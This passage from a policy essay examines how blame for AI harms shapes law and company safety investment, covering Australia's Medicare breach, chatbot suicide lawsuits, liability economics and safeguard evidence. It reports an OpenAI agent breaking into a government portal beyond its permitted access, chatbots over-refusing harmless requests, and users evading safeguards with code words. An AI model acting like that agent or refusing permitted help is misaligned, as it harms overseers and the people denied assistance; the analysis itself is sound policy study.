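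Virginia's legislature also put off a decision, sending two chatbot bills for study in 2026. In an Ipsos survey that JCOTS cites, 60% of Americans favoured government regulation to keep AI outputs from causing harm. Such general support doesn't show a governor which restrictions people would accept, and it lets companies argue over details that few voters follow.

### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

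A breach of an Australian government website shows how officials assign blame when an AI system causes harm but nobody dies and no user acted maliciously. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

On June 19, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. Staff there didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours,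 and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website closely resembles the version of the bank-hacking story in which Henry asks only for money and the AI decides to hack. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than Henry in that version, but Australian officials instead blamed the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was "extremely concerned" and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

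One reason may be that OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, so there was no one else outside the government to blame. The complaint about the delay was also about what people at OpenAI had done, separate from the agent's choice to break in. The government had its own reasons to focus on the company, because officials had been slow to pass on the warning and the portal was clearly insecure. OpenAI's email explained that the agent had needed no private account or password.

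The breach seems to have done little direct harm. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government still set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. In July, before the government knew of the breach, Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised Albanese for a major speech on AI that ignored the security risks.

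The breach therefore seems to have made ministers treat a known problem as urgent, much as Setzer's death did for legislators in California. Lawmakers can be moved to act without a child's death, but it probably helped that the victim was a government, which could pass laws itself. PocketOS's customers lost more in practical terms but had no comparable influence. Australia has not yet passed its law, so it is too early to know whether official anger at OpenAI will lead to strict rules.

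### What a focus on young victims leaves out

Laws written in response to teenagers' suicides don't cover many other harms that people blame on AI. The table compares three of these laws, assuming each is in force where and when the harm happens.

| Harm | California's SB 243 | Colorado's fault rule | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A teenager dies by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot | Yes, if the operator broke its duties and this led to the death | No | Yes, if a defect caused the death |
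| A chatbot reinforces an adult's delusions and he kills a relative | Mostly no, because the main duties concern suicide and self-harm | No | Possibly, if a defect contributed |
| Hiring software rejects women | No | Yes | No, because discrimination alone isn't a form of damage it covers |
| A coding agent deletes a company's records | No | No | No, because it excludes data used for work |
| An agent breaks into a government website | No | No | No, because it compensates only individuals |

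Victims of the harms in the last two rows could still sue under ordinary negligence or contract law, and AB 316 would stop a defendant in California from blaming the AI. But lawmakers have not given these victims a new right designed for their situation.

Adults can also get less protection when lawmakers concentrate on minors. JCOTS found documented harm among both groups, and several of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI were adults, but ten of the laws passed in 2026 have special provisions for minors. Besides public sympathy, one reason is that the federal executive order discouraging state AI laws makes an exception for child safety, so legislators have a better chance of keeping a law that protects children. SB 243's extra protections for minors also apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out.

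Supporters of this approach can reply that young victims' cases give legislators evidence, such as chat logs and company records, and that Republicans and Democrats who disagree about regulating AI can still agree to protect children. A law prompted by one teenager's case can also help adults, since SB 243's suicide protocol applies to users of any age.

Public agreement is a stronger reason than evidence for starting with laws that protect minors. JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots as limited, and lawsuits involving adults can produce the same kinds of records as those involving children. It makes sense to start where a law can pass, but that doesn't justify leaving adults out later. JCOTS recommends crisis protocols for all users and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents.

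How legislators define an incident can determine what the public learns. One of the Virginia bills would have given chatbot companies 15 days to tell the attorney general about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their product. OpenAI took at least 29 days from documenting the Medicare breach to emailing Services Australia, but a law worded like the Virginia bill would not have required the company to report the breach, because nobody was hurt.

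## Does blame make developers invest in safety?

Blame has probably made AI companies release some safety features sooner, especially for teenagers. Nobody has shown that it made them spend more on safety overall, and most of the data on whether the new features work comes from the companies. Economic theory gives a reason to expect some effect, but the size of that effect depends on how often victims win in court, how juries divide the fault and who ends up paying.

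### When does a precaution pay for itself?

Suppose a company cares only about the damages it might owe. It will take a precaution if

cost < q × s × Δp × H

where q is the chance that a court holds it liable after a harm, s is its share of the fault, Δp is how much the precaution reduces the chance of the harm, and H is the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a precaution reduces the chance of a $10 million harm by 0.1 percentage points, which saves society $10,000 in expected losses. If the harm happens, a court has a 50% chance of holding the company liable. The table uses the shares of fault that two mock jurors assigned to the company in the leaked manuscript case. One juror moved the AI's blame to the company, which brought the company's share to 55%. The other moved the AI's blame to the user and victim, which left the company with 30%.

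| What the company loses if a court holds it liable | Expected saving at 55% of the fault | Expected saving at 30% of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own share of the damages | $2,750 | $1,500 |
| Its own share and that of a user who can't pay | $4,500 | $3,750 |
| Its own share, plus punitive damages in the same ratio as Tesla's | About $15,700 | About $8,500 |
| Only the first $1 million, because an insurer pays the rest | $500 | $500 |

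If the company pays only its own share, it will take a $2,000 precaution when it expects 55% of the fault, but not when it expects 30%. Blame leakage can therefore make products less safe, as well as leaving victims with less money. The company would reject a $5,000 precaution in both cases, although the precaution would save society $10,000.

Punitive damages can make up for harms that never lead to a judgment, but they can also be too high. A company assigned 55% of the fault would then save more from the precaution than society does, so it might spend more on it than the harm justifies. Juries award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, though, so a company would normally expect much less than the table shows.

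Insurance weakens the incentive to invest in safety if the premium stays the same whatever the company does. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful companies less or by refusing to cover products that lack certain safeguards. To do this well, it has to know which safeguards reduce claims, and there have been few chatbot cases to learn from. Some states, including California, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a company there has to pay them itself.

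Bad publicity can cost a company money even if victims don't win in court. If each such harm also lost the company $1 million in business, the precaution would save it another $1,000. A company assigned 30% of the fault would then have enough reason to spend $2,000 on the precaution. But customers have to care enough to leave, and some of ChatGPT's most loyal users wanted to keep the model that families were blaming for deaths.

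The formula also assumes that the precaution doesn't change the company's chance of losing in court. It might in a negligence case, because a company that takes reasonable care isn't liable. If the precaution lowered the chance of harm from 0.003 to 0.002 and courts accepted it as reasonable care, even a company that would otherwise bear 30% of the fault would avoid its whole expected bill of $4,500. Negligence law can give companies a strong reason to meet a clear standard, but courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

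Liability gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company owns. A precaution that reduces the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in ten thousand would save society $10 million on average. But a company worth $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so the precaution would save it at most $100,000 on average, even if a court were certain to find it entirely at fault.

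### What did the companies change, and when?

Several of the best-known safety changes came soon after a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | What had happened shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI acts to stop sexual conversations with minors | Sewell Setzer's mother sued the same day |
| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls and a new way of handling distress; Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers | Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI a week earlier |
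| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors | Several lawsuits, a new California law and a bill in Congress |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o | More lawsuits, many of them over GPT-4o |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued OpenAI in June |

OpenAI had begun some of this work before the Raines sued. A few weeks earlier, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had added reminders to take breaks. On the day of the lawsuit, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. It listed parental controls among its plans.

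A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said the work was "already underway". It also planned to send conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and follow safety rules more consistently. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the announcement "vague promises to do better" (AP, 2025). But OpenAI launched the controls on September 29, and by then it was testing the new routing, according to its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

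No company could build such features in a week, so the lawsuit can't have started all of this work, though it probably affected the schedule. A feature with a less urgent deadline took longer. OpenAI raised the idea of alerting an adult user's trusted contact in August 2025, was still promising it in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), and has since launched it. In that update, the company said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". That may be sincere, but a defendant is unlikely to say that it needed a lawsuit to act.

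Regulators also had influence. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were then reviewing its plan to restructure as a company, which gave them leverage that bereaved families lack.

The reasons for retiring GPT-4o are harder to establish. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer ones had improved enough to replace it. It didn't mention the lawsuits. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima reports that company officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model because its potential for harm was difficult to contain. Lawyers suing the company credited their lawsuits.

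OpenAI had first tried to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users after they protested. This suggests that the company had commercial reasons to drop the model before most of the lawsuits were filed. The growing number of lawsuits may have made it less willing to give in to users a second time. Even then, OpenAI let outside developers continue building products with the model.

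Character.AI made the most costly change, because it stood to lose about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Fortune noted that several lawsuits had already accused the company of endangering children. Its earlier steps were smaller. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes the restrictions on sexual conversations that the company announced on the day Setzer's mother sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) dates Character.AI's parental controls to March 2025.

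No law required Character.AI to go that far. California's SB 243 allows minors to use companion chatbots, and Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill two weeks earlier. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors was only a proposal. Blame and the threat of regulation therefore seem to have changed this company's behavior more than existing law did. The company may also have expected a ban and preferred to choose its own terms.

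A week after the Raines sued OpenAI, Meta told AP that it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers. The lawsuit may not have prompted this change, because Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A year later, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That order is the clearest example in this section of a lawsuit forcing a company to change.

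### Do the new safeguards work?

OpenAI has published the most detailed results. It updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the August version of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. The company also estimated that unacceptable replies in real conversations on these subjects fell by 65%.

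These are large improvements, but OpenAI decided what counted as an acceptable reply and ran the tests. Clinicians who reviewed replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The 65% figure also comes without a starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave many more dangerous replies than a fall from 1% to 0.35%. Even a low failure rate matters because so many people use the product. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

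In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), Ersoz, Afroogh and other researchers outside OpenAI tested the company's parental controls. They sent ChatGPT prompts on seven kinds of risk from a child's account and checked the parent's inbox for alerts. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, and pornography and health produced some. Fraud, privacy violations, hate speech and malware produced none. ChatGPT gave fewer inappropriate replies than older models had, but it also refused harmless requests, such as questions about anatomy homework.

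OpenAI designed the system mainly to detect acute distress, so the missing alerts are less damning than they sound. A bigger weakness is that parents have to set it up. The strongest controls work only on linked accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. OpenAI partly addressed this by automatically applying basic protections to anyone it estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

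Age verification is also the weak point of Character.AI's ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of Character.AI's young users, says that anecdotally they still get access, and that signing up with a false age is easy. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many do.

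Safety changes can hurt people too. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company removed or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 cases, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose when the changes took effect.

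This doesn't show that the changes caused suicides. The researchers used software to classify what people wrote, and a community may write more about distress because its most upset members post more often. They also couldn't measure any harm that the restrictions prevented. Reactions were worse on several measures when companies gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations, which suggests that such help could make reactions less severe. Companies offered none in 22 of the 30 cases.

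Some young users want narrower limits than a total ban. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that they supported blocking sexual material but objected to losing a chatbot that had helped them through hard times. But one reported that a chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. A total ban prevents this only if the company knows the user's age.

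Independent researchers could do more to check whether chatbots are improving, and they could use the method from *SAFE-Teen* (2026). *SAFE-Teen* simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers in difficulty and 18 chatbots, with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager. Repeating the same conversations on each new model would show whether a company's chatbots improve after a lawsuit, and whether chatbots from companies that haven't been sued improve as much.

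### The case that liability backfires

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, say they think that suing chatbot companies could make users less safe. Many people use chatbots for emotional support, including many who would never call a crisis line, and no company can prevent every suicide among them. Miers and Yeh argue that if a company is liable whenever a suicide follows a conversation, it will protect itself by giving out a hotline number at the first sign of sadness or by ending the conversation.

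Miers and Yeh think either response can make things worse. People who already know about the hotline may feel dismissed, and someone who has just begun to talk may stop. They also expect companies to have less reason to improve their chatbots' support, since every attempt could lead to another lawsuit. They would prefer public funding for better tools and perhaps a legal shield like Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

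The prediction about defensive behaviour is plausible. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who helped test three chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told AP that risk-averse lawyers might want a chatbot to refuse anything containing the word "suicide". In that test, Google's Gemini often refused to give even basic statistics. The test shows that chatbots can be too cautious, but the researchers finished it before the Raines sued, so it isn't evidence that lawsuits made them so.

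Companies' later actions only partly support Miers and Yeh. Meta and Character.AI did what Miers and Yeh feared, closing off subjects or whole kinds of conversation to teenagers. OpenAI added more hotline referrals, but it also consulted more than 170 clinicians and trained its models to respond with more care. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that keeps short notes on serious warning signs so that ChatGPT can recognise danger across separate conversations. By Miers and Yeh's argument, liability should have discouraged this sort of investment. OpenAI may have acted differently because emotional conversations are a large part of what people want from ChatGPT, so it would lose more by refusing them.

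Miers and Yeh also overstate the legal risk, because a family has to prove much more than that a conversation came before the death. Their argument is stronger if companies can't predict what courts will accept, because uncertain companies may choose the bluntest response.

Supporters of liability reply that without it, companies have too little reason to care about safety. Johanna Löchner, a psychologist quoted in DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025), says chatbot companies want to maximise use, not health, and that holding them accountable could give them an incentive to take more responsibility. Ryan McBain, who led the research that Mehrotra worked on, told AP that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public is relying on companies to regulate themselves.

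I think the best compromise would be to protect companies that pass an independent test of how their chatbots handle a crisis, and leave the rest fully liable. This would reduce the uncertainty that worries Miers and Yeh without rewarding companies that do nothing. It would work only if the test were hard to game and penalised needless refusals as well as dangerous replies.

### What happened in other industries?

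Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* defends Miers and Yeh by comparing chatbots with early internet services. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court held a service liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards. Services that moderated nothing therefore seemed to face less legal risk. Congress passed Section 230 so that companies could remove harmful posts without becoming liable for the posts they left up.

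Chatbot companies could face a similar problem, since a system that detects suicidal users also creates evidence that the company knew about them. But a chatbot company can be liable for a defective design even if it never checks for such users, because its own product writes the replies, while a website that ignores its users' posts only hosts them. One Techdirt reader compared chatbots to physical products instead, arguing that shops would stop selling a product that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves, however useful others found it.

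Medicine has better data. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly Americans with heart disease fell by 5% to 9% in states that limited malpractice liability, without a notable rise in deaths or serious complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide care that did little for these patients. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical implants after lawsuits made raw-material suppliers wary.

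Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. In the 1980s, when malpractice insurance was expensive, American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on past claims to learn what had gone wrong, and their professional society set standards for monitoring patients. Deaths fell over the following years. Monitoring equipment was also improving, so liability doesn't explain the whole decline, but studying the claims helped doctors learn which precautions mattered.

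These examples suggest that liability does the most good when people can use claims to learn which precautions work. Chatbot companies cannot yet do this, because many cases end in confidential settlements and no court has decided what went wrong in a chatbot death.

### Does blame direct effort to the wrong harms?

The formula predicts that companies will neglect harms that nobody can trace to them. Suppose a chatbot disturbs the sleep of 10 million people and costs each $10. The total loss is $100 million, but few users would connect their poor sleep to the chatbot, and none would sue over $10. A single death that leaves a chat log may cause a much smaller financial loss and still worry the company more. Harms that have never happened are also easy to neglect, because there are no victims who could sue or attract news coverage.

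OpenAI's recent work partly fits this prediction. The notes on warning signs cover suicide, self-harm and violence against others, the subjects of many lawsuits against the company. OpenAI said it "may explore" similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. In July 2026, five months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it also began telling parents if it had banned a teenager's linked account for violent activity.

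But OpenAI has also tested for a harm that rarely leads to a lawsuit on its own. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance on chatbots, which develops gradually, to its standard safety tests. It reported that unacceptable replies in this area fell by about 80%, its largest improvement. OpenAI also has separate safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, so leaving those risks out of one project doesn't show that it neglects them.

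Researchers can't tell whether blame diverts effort from one risk to another, because companies don't publish how many staff and how much computing power they devote to each risk, or how this changed after major lawsuits. Some redirection would be sensible, since a death can reveal a danger that the company had underestimated. Redirection would be harmful only if teams dropped more valuable work to deal with the most publicised cases.

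Users can also move their risky conversations elsewhere. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that many participants had moved their companions from ChatGPT to other services, including Grok and Gemini, or to models on their own computers. Some used code words to avoid ChatGPT's safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some users were building their own versions shortly before OpenAI retired the model. If blame falls on one famous company, its safest response may push the most attached users towards products with weaker protections.

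### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage testing?

A company that tests its product may create evidence against itself. The Raines' lawyers, for example, cite messages that OpenAI's own systems flagged. A cautious lawyer might advise other companies to scan conversations less closely, or not to record what they find.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers it could have discovered, even if it never looked for them. Good test records can help a defendant prove it was careful. California bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things, but its courts don't apply that rule to strict product liability.

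Lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from publishing some data that could reflect badly on it. Two months after the Raines sued, it released its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. In August 2026, it expanded its published safety reports to include tests of how its models treat users under 18. It also built the system of notes on warning signs, even though those notes could become evidence in future cases.

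Companies may still be selective about what they publish. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but its announcement didn't give the rate before or after. Outsiders can't tell whether it left out the rates for legal reasons, commercial reasons or convenience. If every company had to publish results from the same independent tests, none could gain much by not looking for safety problems.
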